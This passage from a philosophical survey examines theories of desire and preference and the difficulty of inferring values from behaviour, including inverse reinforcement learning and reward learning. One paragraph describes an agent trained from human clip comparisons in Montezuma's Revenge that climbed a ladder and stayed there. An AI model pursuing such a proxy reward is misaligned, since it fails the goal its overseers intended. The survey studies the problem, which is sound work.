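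Carolyn Morillo tried to use neuroscience to settle the order of pleasure and desire. She argued that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine, and that these releases, together with beliefs, cause action. Since that is the role of desire, pleasure would be desire. Her argument now looks weak because "liking" does not seem to need dopamine.

Addiction is also a problem for the pleasure theory. If the smoker's pull towards cigarettes has grown while her enjoyment has faded, the theory seems to imply that she wants them less than she used to. A pleasure theorist could reply that she now smokes to escape the misery of going without, and that the theory defines desire partly in terms of displeasure. That may be true of many smokers, but the reply wouldn't work for an addict who felt a powerful pull and no distress at resisting it.

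### Reward-based learning

Fred Dretske linked desire to learning by arguing that what a creature wants determines which outcomes will reinforce its behaviour. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), which holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. He agrees with Morillo that the dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the familiar signs of desire, but he considers pleasure one of the system's effects. He identifies desire with the underlying mechanism, which people may know only by its signs.

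One advantage of Schroeder's theory is that it separates the strength of a desire from its effects. A father's readiness to act for his daughter's welfare drops when he is sleepy or in a low mood, or when the benefit is a month away. He may dread her being bitten by a dog far more than her catching chicken pox, even if he thinks the two would harm her about equally. Yet how much he wants her to do well doesn't seem to change. A theory that measures a desire by his actions or feelings has to explain why those vary when the desire doesn't. Schroeder can say that the desire stays the same while tiredness and familiarity alter its effects.

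Schroeder's theory allows for a very strange kind of creature. It could want sunny days without feeling good about them, minding clouds or tending to do anything about either, provided that representations of sunshine drove its learning. The Weather Watchers are easier to recognise as creatures with desires. Schroeder's defenders can answer that everyday ideas about desire don't determine what desire is, just as everyday ideas about water didn't determine its chemistry.

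That answer depends on the reward system being one mechanism with one job, which is less certain given the recordings of dopamine responding to errors about neutral cues. Drugs are also a problem for the theory. Nicotine acts on the dopamine system chemically, so it could drive learning whether or not the brain represents smoking as a reward. If so, the theory might imply that a smoker has a huge craving but only a small desire. A defender might welcome this result, though most people wouldn't describe an addict that way.

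### Seeming good

Other theories explain desire by how things look to the person who wants them. Socrates may have thought that wanting something is just believing that it is good. Stampe and Graham Oddie separately proposed a perceptual version, in which wanting something is having it appear good. They compare this appearance to seeing that a man looks like Mikhail Gorbachev, a complex perception that can persist even in someone who knows he isn't Gorbachev.

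In Gary Watson's example, a squash player who has just lost feels like smashing her racket into her opponent's face. She may believe that this would be terrible, but a defender of the perceptual view can say that it looks good to her at that moment. Likewise, the smoker's cigarette could look good to her after lunch even though she believes that it is bad for her. Stampe also points out that a person can consistently say "I believe it's good, but it doesn't seem good to me", whereas "I want it, but it doesn't seem good to me" sounds wrong. On the perceptual view, the radio man has an urge but no desire.

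Rats are a hard case for the view that wanting something involves its seeming good. They want to get away from cats, yet they seem to have no concept of goodness and perhaps no way of perceiving it. If rats can want things that don't seem good to them, it is not clear why people should be different.

*Desires, Values and Norms* keeps the idea that desires present their objects in a certain way, but replaces "good" with "ought to be". The proposal comes from the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, who thought that emotions present values and desires present norms. "Ought" here covers any kind of norm, so the view doesn't turn every desire into a moral duty. The paper's main argument is that desire behaves like obligation under negation, while goodness does not. "You must go" is equivalent to "you must not fail to go", so obligation and prohibition define each other. Similarly, the paper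 claims, wanting something is equivalent to being averse to its absence. But good and bad aren't related in this way, since it would be good if a stranger gave you flowers, but it isn't bad that nobody does.

That last step is open to doubt, because someone might mildly want the flowers and not mind at all if they never came. People also seem to stop desiring a thing once they believe they have it. Lauria, in *The Logic of the Liver*, counts this against both the goodness view and the action view, and defends a version of the ought view. But *Desires, Values and Norms* accepts that things can already be as they ought to be, so a desire must involve more than the appearance of an ought.

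T. M. Scanlon instead explains desire through attention. A person has a desire in his "directed-attention" sense if the thought of something keeps occurring to her in a favourable light and her attention keeps turning to considerations in its favour. This describes cravings well. After lunch, the smoker keeps thinking about the packet, her hard morning and how little harm one more cigarette would do. Scanlon offers this only as a sufficient condition for desire, and it fits active desires better than those a person has while asleep. It also leaves out much of how desire affects attention. A fan who wants Ohio State to win a football game will notice strangers talking about the game, although their conversation doesn't count in favour of the team winning.

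### The whole pattern

On a holistic theory, a creature has a desire if it shows enough of the usual signs, such as acting to get something, enjoying it, attending to it and judging it good, but no single sign is essential. For functionalists such as David Lewis, the desire is an inner state that plays enough of these causal roles. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson, it is a state of the whole person, who has it if the best overall interpretation of her behaviour attributes it to her.

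If the brain settles each choice as it arises and stores no ranking, the two versions could differ on whether a person has a given desire. A functionalist who looked for an inner state corresponding to the smoker's desire for health might not find one. An interpretationist could still say that she wants to be healthy, because this makes the best sense of what she does over a year.

"Enough" is vague, and critics may want a firmer answer about the radio man, who has one sign of desire and lacks most of the others. For the addict, though, the vagueness seems accurate. Suppose the smoker reaches for a cigarette most days after lunch and feels a strong pull but little enjoyment. She has also bought nicotine patches and sincerely says that her health matters more. The theories then give different answers about what she wants:

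| Theory | Part of the process | What the smoker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | Policy, where it responds to beliefs about results | The cigarette, and also to quit, since she bought the patches |
| Pleasure | Hedonic response | Good health, if the thought of it pleases her; the cigarette only if going without it upsets her |
| Reward-based learning | Reward system | Whatever her brain represents as a reward, which may or may not include smoking |
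| Appearance of goodness or of an ought | Valence, on one account of what it is | The cigarette when it looks good to her, and health when that does |
| Directed attention | The thoughts that keep returning | The cigarette after lunch |
| Functional or interpretive role | No single part | Both, each to some degree |
| Belief in goodness | Her judgement | Health, and not the cigarette |

Only Schroeder and Morillo tied their theories to a particular brain system, so the other entries in the middle column are rough matches. Still, the table shows that "whatever a person wants" is less definite than it sounds. Someone who plans to record all the smoker's wants and leave philosophy for later must first choose one of these theories of desire.

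### Does valence describe or command?

How well valence matches the appearance of goodness depends on what valence is. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) uses the word for the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling, mood or felt desire. This is narrower than Byrnes's use, which separates valence from pleasure. Carruthers also separates valence from urges to act. When a bear approaches, for example, the brain's appraisal of danger produces an impulse to run and, independently, the unpleasantness of fear. Valence affects action mostly through decisions. A person imagines several options, feels more or less good or bad about each, and generally chooses the one that feels best.

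Carruthers defends evaluativism, the view that valence represents value. Valence does this without concepts, much as we can glance at two crowds and get an impression of which is larger without counting. He thinks it specifically represents adaptive value, because it carries information about things that have helped or harmed survival and reproduction, or about cues that predict such things. This offers an answer to the problem about rats, because food could seem good to a rat that has no concept of goodness.

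His opponents, Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, think valence is a command about the experience it belongs to. Pleasure amounts to "more of this!" and pain to "less of this!". Carruthers gives several arguments against them:

- Valence guides learning and choice because it carries information about value. Imperativists should therefore admit that it at least represents value, and once they do, the command explains nothing further.
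- One would expect a command to do something to involve brain regions that plan action, such as the premotor cortex. The evidence places valence mainly in other networks, including the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex.
- A gruesome accident holds people's attention even though it is horrible to look at. "Less of this!" should make them look away, whereas a representation of something bad would give them cause to look.

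In one of the cases Barlassina gives in reply, a crowd applauds a general and a saint. Both seem to evaluate their achievements in the same way, and both feel proud, but the general enjoys his pride while the saint is mortified by his. Carruthers answers that the saint makes a second appraisal. The saint notices that he is proud, and his pride seems bad to him because he thinks he should be humble.

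This is plausible, but an imperativist can give the same kind of explanation. The accident might produce both "less of this!" because it is horrible and "more of this!" because people are curious. The argument about brain regions isn't decisive either, since it rests on a guess about where a command would have to be. The argument from information is stronger and gives good reason to think that valence represents value, though it can't rule out that valence also includes a command.

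Carruthers argues that if valence underlies every decision and consists of commands about experience, then everyone always acts to get certain experiences for themselves. A smoker who quits for her children's sake would really be seeking a feeling. If valence instead represents value in the world, she can be quitting for her children, as she believes she is.

Unlike a command, a representation can be false, so a smoker's valence is mistaken if a cigarette feels good to her although smoking has no adaptive value. But the mistake is about fitness, and correcting it would align her feelings with survival and reproduction, which may not be what she values.

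### Is desiring something believing it good?

Followers of David Hume hold that beliefs and desires are separate, so no belief by itself rationally requires a desire. If desires were instead beliefs about what is good, evidence or argument could correct a craving as they can correct an opinion, and it would be easier to get from wants to values.

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis describes a case that seems to go against Hume. Your department has to choose between two job candidates. You would much rather have the pleasant one as a colleague, but you vote for the unpleasant one because you believe that would be best. It looks as if a belief has moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you do want to hire the unpleasant candidate, though without enthusiasm.

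His opponent can then say that a cold desire just is a belief about what is good. Lewis turned this into a precise claim. Let C(A) be a person's credence in A, meaning her degree of belief from 0 to 1, and let V(A) be how desirable A is to her, on a scale that also runs from 0 to 1. Write A° (pronounced "A-halo") for the proposition that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis states that for every A, whatever the person's credences,

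V(A) = C(A°)

If the smoker is 60% confident that quitting would be good, quitting has a desirability of 0.6 for her. Lewis argued that nobody who revises her beliefs rationally can go on satisfying this equation. His original proof is complicated, but he gave a simpler one in 1996, which Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate in roughly these steps:

1. The thesis has to hold after the person learns something as well as before. Suppose she learns that A is true. Her new credence in A° is her old credence in A° given A, written C(A°|A), so A's new desirability must equal that.
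2. Learning that A is true should not change how desirable A is. Bradley and List call this the invariance requirement.
3. The old and new desirability of A are therefore equal, so C(A°|A) = C(A°). Whether A is true and whether A is good must be independent of each other in her mind.
4. Ordinary learning can destroy that independence, so the thesis will fail for someone who satisfied it before.

The invariance requirement comes from the decision theory that Lewis was using, which Richard Jeffrey developed. There the desirability of A is an average over all the possible worlds w in which A is true:

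V(A) = Σ V(w) C(w|A)

The weights already assume that A is true. Learning A leaves them as they were, and so leaves the average unchanged.

To see the fourth step at work, let A be that the smoker quits, and suppose that her credences are as follows:

| | Quitting is good | Quitting is not good |
|---|---|---|
| She quits | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| She doesn't quit | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her credence that quitting is good is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Given that she quits, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, which is also 0.6, so independence holds. Now a doctor she trusts tells her, without explaining, that it won't turn out both that she quits and that quitting is good. The top left cell falls to 0, and the other three, which add up to 0.7, are scaled up proportionally to add up to 1. Her credence that quitting is good becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Given that she quits, it is 0. Under the thesis, the desirability of quitting is now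 about 0.43 and would drop to 0 if she learned that she was going to quit, but under invariance, learning this can't change it.

#### Changing the thesis

One reply is that Lewis's equation misstated what his opponents believed. *Defending desire-as-belief* (Price, 1989) suggested in effect that a person should judge how good A is on the supposition that A is true, which gives V(A) = C(A°|A). In the example, the desirability of quitting falls from 0.6 to 0 as soon as the doctor speaks, and learning that she will quit doesn't change it again. This is also the commonsense response for someone who trusts the doctor.

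Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, allows for degrees of goodness. He argues that a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness, and that this is consistent with decision theory. So a small chance of something wonderful can be as desirable as a larger chance of something pleasant. Broome thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept this view, which means Lewis's proof doesn't refute it but also makes it less useful for deciding between them.

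Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek questioned Lewis's use of Jeffrey's decision theory in his proof. They argued that an opponent of Hume might avoid Lewis's result by using a different decision theory, or by replying that the result applies only to impossibly idealised agents. The first reply is limited because versions of the proof also work in some rival theories. The second has some appeal for anyone interested in actual smokers, who don't have exact credences about everything.

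In *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), Hájek and Philip Pettit later pointed out another loophole, which is that Lewis keeps the proposition A° fixed while the person's credences change. If "good" means something like "good by my present lights", A° can become a different proposition when her state of mind changes, and the proof no longer works. Lewis had foreseen this response and thought it too easy, since some suitable proposition can always be found and nothing makes it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that several established theories of ethics do make goodness depend on the state of the person judging.

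#### Questioning invariance

Bradley and List keep Lewis's equation for a restricted range of cases. They divide each possible world into its plain facts and its evaluative facts, and assume that a person's credences about the two are independent. Learning a plain fact then does not change her purely evaluative beliefs, so the thesis and invariance can both hold. The doctor's news links what will happen to what is good, so it is not a plain fact.

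The restriction is severe because it excludes questions like whether quitting is good for the smoker, which depends partly on medicine and so isn't purely evaluative. Bradley and List think the thesis is most defensible when A is a complete description of the plain facts.

They would give up invariance where facts and values are linked in a person's mind. In their example, a decathlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump may hope that the right standard of athletic ability favours jumpers. If she learns that she will sprint well, she may come to hope that it favours sprinters. They conclude that Lewis's argument works only where one of its premises is implausible.

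Philosophers still disagree about whether invariance is optional. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject it and claim that it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis assumed. Stefánsson had argued earlier that a proposition stops being news once a person knows it, so its desirability as news should fall to zero. Schwarz objects that invariance follows from Jeffrey's definition, by the reasoning about averages above. The answer depends largely on whether the zero point of the desirability scale moves when someone learns something. Good news loses its value once learned if zero always means "no better than what I now expect", but keeps it if the scale stays fixed.

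Lewis's proof therefore rules out one exact equation but not several similar claims. Those claims describe how a rational person's desires would relate to her beliefs, so they don't show that real desires follow beliefs about goodness. The smoker's craving after lunch may not be rational in that sense. Bradley and Stefánsson add that even a Humean can accept desire-as-belief, because the thesis concerns what rationality requires and leaves open what goodness is. If goodness for the smoker consists in what she desires, her beliefs about it could match her desires perfectly without giving her an independent reason to quit.

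## Preferences and what it takes to infer them

Economists mostly work with preferences rather than asking what a desire is. A preference ranks one option above another. The smoker can desire a cigarette without comparing it to anything, but she can only prefer it to something else, such as an apple or the money in her pocket. Choices seem to reveal such rankings. If she buys a packet, for example, that suggests she prefers it to the money she paid. But inferring a preference from that purchase requires assumptions about her beliefs, the mistakes she makes and how her mind turns wants into actions.

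### Choice, judgement and disposition

Revealed preference theory, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, holds that preferences are just patterns in choices. On this view, if the smoker keeps buying cigarettes when she could have kept the money, she prefers the cigarettes, and nothing in her head could show otherwise. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this kind of view behaviourism because it treats preferences and beliefs as constructs that redescribe how people are disposed to behave. Mentalists think preferences and beliefs are real phenomena in their own right.

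The usual objection to the behaviourist is that choices also depend on beliefs. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. A behaviourist can say that Ben chose "the can he took for tuna", but that description already includes a belief. Johanna Thoma argued in 2021 that this is a small concession, because a preference can still be a pattern in choices among options even if beliefs help to describe those options. This is a minority view among philosophers. Thoma reports in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophical decision theorists are mentalists, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects three strategies for reviving the behavioural view.

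Daniel Hausman's mentalist account describes a preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning that it takes in everything the person considers relevant, including duty, cost and habit as well as enjoyment. In everyday speech, someone can visit a dull uncle out of duty although she would prefer to stay at home. In Hausman's sense she prefers to visit, because her preference already takes duty into account. Unlike revealed preference theory, his account can also describe a smoker who judges that, all things considered, she would rather not smoke, and then smokes anyway.

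Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, argues that preferences are dispositions, rather than behaviour or mental states. These dispositions depend on beliefs, and many different mechanisms can produce them. Glass and dry biscuits are both fragile, though their structures have little in common. Similarly, different mechanisms might dispose a person or a company to choose the cheaper of two suppliers, and a rat to choose the nearer of two feeding sites. Guala thinks this explains why economists are reluctant to say what preferences are. The account would also fit a brain that makes each choice as it comes and stores no ranking. But the radio man is a problem for this account, as he is for the action theory of desire.

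### Rankings that change with the question

Whichever account is right, a preference is of little use to an economist unless it stays put when the question changes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that it often doesn't. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. A pair from a later version of the experiment looks like this:

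| | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 of winning $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 of winning $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Anyone with a single ranking should ask more for the bet she chose. But of 173 students in the first experiment, 127 (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found similar reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

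In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this work as it applied to economics. They suspected, among other things, that the students had no reason to think hard, so they paid one group a flat fee and let the other play for real money, under a selling procedure meant to reward people for stating their true price. When people in the flat-fee group chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time, and with real money at stake this rose to 70%. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, occurred in only 10 to 13% of cases. Carelessness would have produced a more even split between the two kinds of reversal, and real money should have reduced it.

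The usual explanation is that the two questions prompt different ways of thinking. People naming a price start from the $16 and adjust downwards too little, whereas people choosing give more weight to the chance of winning. On this account, many of them had no price in mind before they were asked, and the question helped produce the one they gave.

Preference reversals could also occur because people have a stable preference that pricing measures badly. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash that lay between the prices they had given the two bets. About two thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot, since people priced it above the cash sum but then chose the cash. Only about a tenth involved circular choices. The choices were therefore mostly consistent with each other, and the evidence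 that preferences are constructed is strongest for prices.

But choices can shift too. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) cites an experiment by Read and Van Leeuwen in which workers chose between an apple and a chocolate bar for delivery a week later. Their choices depended on whether the experimenters asked early or late in the afternoon.

### Keeping the consistent part

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options despite such shifts. They describe a choice by the options available and an ancillary condition, which is anything that influences the choice without changing the options, such as the time of day. Option x counts as better than option y only if, under every ancillary condition in an admissible domain, the person never chooses y when x is available.

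Suppose the smoker can have a cigarette, a nicotine patch or neither, and that her choices follow these rankings:

| Condition | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before breakfast | Patch | Neither | Cigarette |
| After lunch | Cigarette | Patch | Neither |

The only comparison left is that a patch is better than nothing. A cigarette and a patch can't be ranked against each other, because she chooses one in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

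To get an answer, an analyst can narrow the domain by excluding choices the smoker makes when she misunderstands her options or processes information badly. The cigarette comes last if the analyst drops her choices after lunch, reasoning that craving distorts them, but first if the analyst drops her choices before breakfast, reasoning that she has forgotten how hard an afternoon without nicotine is. The method is cautious and makes clear which choices it uses, but to select them the analyst must already decide whether her craving is a mistake, which is the question that makes her case hard.

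### Subtracting the errors

Preference purification is more ambitious, since it starts from people's choices and tries to remove the effects of error. One version, by Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker, is mainly for doctors and others who act on behalf of clients. They first fit cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people actually decide under risk, to a client's hypothetical choices. From that they derive an expected utility model, which they take to describe how the client ought to decide. For example, a patient might turn down an operation because she treats a 1% risk of death as if it were 5%. The purified model would keep her views about death and disability but weigh the risk as 1%.

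Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this makes sense only if the patient contains an inner rational agent. They read purification as assuming that some mechanism in her produces coherent preferences, and that a psychological shell of other mechanisms distorts them before they show in her choices. No plausible psychological theory describes such a mechanism, and if it doesn't exist, removing the shell won't reveal coherent preferences. They are willing to correct clear-cut cognitive errors, but they suggest that economists who purify a whole set of preferences may just be tidying data to fit a favoured model.

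Hausman accepts that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. He describes a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges harm it, but who occasionally binges and regrets it straight afterwards. He thinks it is uncontroversial that, even when she prefers cake to fruit, she would prefer fruit if she were fully rational. He infers this from her general concern for her health, her knowledge and her regret, without assuming any hidden mechanism.

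Beck uses structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she came to have them, to turn this reply into a definition. One requirement is that if she intends an end and believes that some means is both necessary for it and up to her, she intends the means. Her purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of her who meets all such requirements and otherwise differs from her as little as possible. Beck compares purifying preferences to tidying a room, whereas Infante and his colleagues have in mind peeling an onion.

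Beck's definition answers the objection about inner agents, but, as he recognises, the phrase "as little as possible" is a problem. The smoker intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires not smoking, and intends to smoke. She would become coherent if she dropped either intention or came to believe that smoking is harmless. Each repair changes one or two attitudes, so something besides coherence is needed to choose between them. Her regret seems to be a reason to choose health, but it is one more attitude, and a smoker who stopped regretting her cigarettes would be perfectly coherent too.

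To explain why the preferences of an imaginary person should matter to a real one, Beck draws on Hausman and Michael McPherson, who treat preferences as evidence about welfare. Preferences count as evidence only if they concern the person's own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and are free of rational flaws, and even then the evidence is fallible. On this view, a hypothetical preference can be informative even if nobody holds it. This is useful to an economist who wants to know what would be good for the smoker, but less useful for working out what the smoker values, because she might value something that does her no good.

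### Working backwards from behaviour

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulties when they tried to automate the inference. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from a policy and looks for the reward function behind it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it closely matches a family of models that economists had been using since the 1980s. In both fields, the standard assumption is that a person in state s takes action a with probability

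π(a|s) = exp[Q(s,a)/σ] / Σ exp[Q(s,a′)/σ]

where Q(s,a) is the immediate reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and σ (sigma) sets how noisy her choices look. Suppose the smoker lights up after 80% of lunches, and let σ = 1. Then Q for smoking exceeds Q for abstaining by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

Her behaviour fixes that difference and nothing more. Some of the 1.39 may come from the cigarette itself, and the rest from the calmer afternoon she expects after it. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always fit her behaviour perfectly by declaring the reward for each action to be log π(a|s), the logarithm of how often she takes it. In terms of her true reward r, with discount factor γ as before, this trivial answer equals

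r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

where E[V(s′)] is the value she expects of the state that follows. It packs her hopes for the afternoon into the reward for the cigarette. It predicts exactly what she does now, but it may go wrong if her afternoons become calm for some other reason.

More data can help with this. If researchers watch someone in two environments that work differently enough, and she chooses in the assumed way in both, they can recover her reward up to a constant. For some purposes, a rough answer is enough. Rawat and Rust describe a model of drivers' route preferences, fitted to 110 million trips on Google Maps, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24% without having to explain why drivers prefer some routes to others.

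#### Reward or total preference

De Font-Reaulx argues that the method, strictly speaking, recovers people's preferences and not the reward function that helped to form them. In the theory of motivation he relies on, choices follow the total value of an outcome, which includes its predicted effects as well as its reward. For an outcome o that affects other outcomes x, he writes the total as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

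where r(o) is what o is worth in itself and Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that flu is worth −10 to her and no flu is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 40% to 10%. The vaccine then raises her expected value from −4 to −1, an impact of 3. If the sore arm is worth −0.5, being vaccinated has a total value of 2.5. An observer who mistakes that 2.5 for a reward will conclude that Miriam enjoys being vaccinated and miss that she cares about avoiding flu. If she became immune by other means, the total would fall to −0.5 and she would skip the vaccine, but a machine using the inferred reward would still book it for her.

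This claim is right about what we can infer from behaviour alone, since the trivial reward above has the same fault, but it is too strong about the whole method. A model that includes flu among its states and gets Miriam's beliefs about vaccines right can distinguish the sore arm from the protection. In practice, though, few models of a person's life include everything she is trying to bring about.

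Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a sharper result for learning a reward from human feedback, where people compare short clips of behaviour. The algorithm assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people also consider where a clip leaves off, much as someone may pick vegetables over ice cream for the sake of her health. Take two one-step clips that begin in the same state and end in states s₁ and s₁′. If people judge the end of a clip by its value, the learned reward r̂ has to satisfy

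r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V(s₁) − V(s₁′)

With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

The mixture can do harm. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human comparisons. A player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People favoured clips that showed progress up the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top and stayed there. An assistant that learned from the smoker's purchases might likewise keep ordering patches long after she had quit.

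To remedy this, Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose modeling people as choosing based on both past reward and expected future value. An algorithm that does this can infer people's goals whatever they believe. This too depends on people choosing as the model describes.

The reward isn't obviously the better thing to recover. The smoker's craving was trained largely by nicotine's effect on her brain, and few people would look there for her values. Her total preference at least reflects what she knows and what she is aiming at, though it also reflects her mistakes. De Font-Reaulx ends with a person who values smoking only because she falsely believes that it barely affects her health, and asks whether an AI should help her smoke. If the AI had only her ranking of cigarettes, it could not identify the false belief behind that ranking.

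### When the errors are unknown

Most of these methods treat departures from the best choice as random noise. But the smoker's lapses aren't random, since they happen after lunch and in company. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer about someone's preferences when that person's rationality is also unknown.

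They split a person into a reward function R, which scores her actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and confusion. Her policy π is what the planner produces:

p(R) = π

To make the problem as easy as possible, they let the observer know the policy completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Further watching then adds nothing. The observer has to split π into a planner and a reward function, and many pairs fit:

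| Planner | Reward function | Her cigarette after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Loves smoking | What she wants |
| Biased towards immediate relief | Wants to quit | A lapse |
| Anti-rational, always picks the worst action | Hates smoking | The opposite of what she wants |
| Ignores rewards and simply carries out π | Scores everything 0 | Neither, as she has no preferences |

Any reward function will fit, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. What she says doesn't show which one is right, because speech is also behaviour. "I want to quit" is already part of π, and the rational smoker in the top row can have a reward function that gives her a point for saying it. Whatever an assistant acting on her behalf does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its regret, the shortfall from the best it could have done, at least half the worst possible.

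#### Why simplicity doesn't help

A scientist faced with many theories that fit the data normally picks the simplest, and the pairs in the last two rows look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity favours the contrived pairs. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Any pair that fits can generate π just by applying the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
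2. Three degenerate pairs need only π and a few more lines of code. One is the planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything. Another is a greedy planner, which takes whatever scores highest right now, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The third puts a minus sign in front of both the greedy planner and its reward.
3. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
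4. A sensible pair, such as a biased planner with a wish to quit, also records how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants. That is extra information, so the pair is probably more complex.

Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a theory's probability. Suppose π takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair 1,020 and the sensible pair 1,100. The degenerate pair then starts out 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times as probable as the sensible one. Since both pairs predict the same behaviour, no observation can change this ratio.

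The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They can't define a "sensible" pair formally, because a definition would come close to solving the problem. Their evidence is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and in the same person over time. This suggests the judgements contain much information that isn't in the behaviour. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could design an odd language in which the sensible pair is very short.

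Another part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function in the sensible pair gives a smoker who wants the reverse of everything the sensible smoker wants and pursues her aims in reverse, so she behaves identically. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. Even if sensible pairs turned out to be the simplest of all, we couldn't use simplicity to distinguish wanting to quit from wanting the opposite. The conclusion about the degenerate pairs still holds when running time is counted as well as length.

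#### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them, and they connect the point to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". Someone makes a normative assumption by taking the smoker's regret as a sign that she made a mistake, and an analyst makes one by dropping her choices after lunch or by repairing her attitudes in a way that keeps the concern for health. Armstrong later used assumptions of this kind to build a method for combining a person's preferences.

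Another way to obtain such assumptions is to study people on tasks where the goal is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone is not enough and proposes training a system to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known. This seems promising where the goal is plain. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis that assumed servers want to win the game and then inferred their mistaken beliefs about where to serve. It is harder to say what the known reward would be for the smoker. One could measure how impulsive she is in a game played for points, but applying the result to cigarettes requires assuming that she makes the same errors in both, and that smoking is an error. Rawat and Rust also note that relatively little work tries to infer the rewards of people with limited rationality, or to tell whether they fail because they can't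 optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

### Opening the box

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an observer who sees only behaviour, but a neuroscientist might one day see how the smoker's brain produces it. They use a poker example to consider this possibility. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, even though the reward functions are exact opposites.

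We could tell whether Alice wants the money by reading her algorithm. In one version, a line of code estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and she calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, the line estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and she calls if the chance is below one half. But we would be relying on variable names such as "chance of winning", and neurons have no such labels. Someone has to work out what each part of the algorithm represents before inferring a preference from it.

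Much of that labelling is ordinary science, so access to the internals removes a good part of the problem. A signal that rises and falls with the strength of the cards, whatever Bob does, probably has something to do with the cards. Access to the smoker's brain could also show whether she reaches for the packet out of habit. It could show that she compares outcomes rather than running through a fixed list of responses, which would be strong evidence against the planner that ignores rewards.

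Researchers could agree about every neuron in a person's brain and still disagree about what she prefers, because they could disagree about which part to call the reward function. If Berridge and Robinson are right, a smoker's "wanting" can grow while her "liking" fades. Suppose a complete map of her brain confirmed this. A researcher who labels "wanting" as the reward would conclude that her planner works well and that she gets what she is after. One who labels "liking" as the reward would conclude that the planner makes a serious mistake most days, when she smokes after lunch. A third might instead use the circuits that are active when she says she wants to see her children grow up.

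## Endorsement and the desires that are a person's own

One way to choose between these labels is to let the smoker decide. She has both the craving and the wish to see her children grow up, but she approves only of the wish. If a doctor offered to remove the craving, she would accept at once, but an offer to remove the wish would horrify her. Philosophers call this relation to a desire endorsement, or identification, and many of them think it distinguishes a person's values from her other desires.

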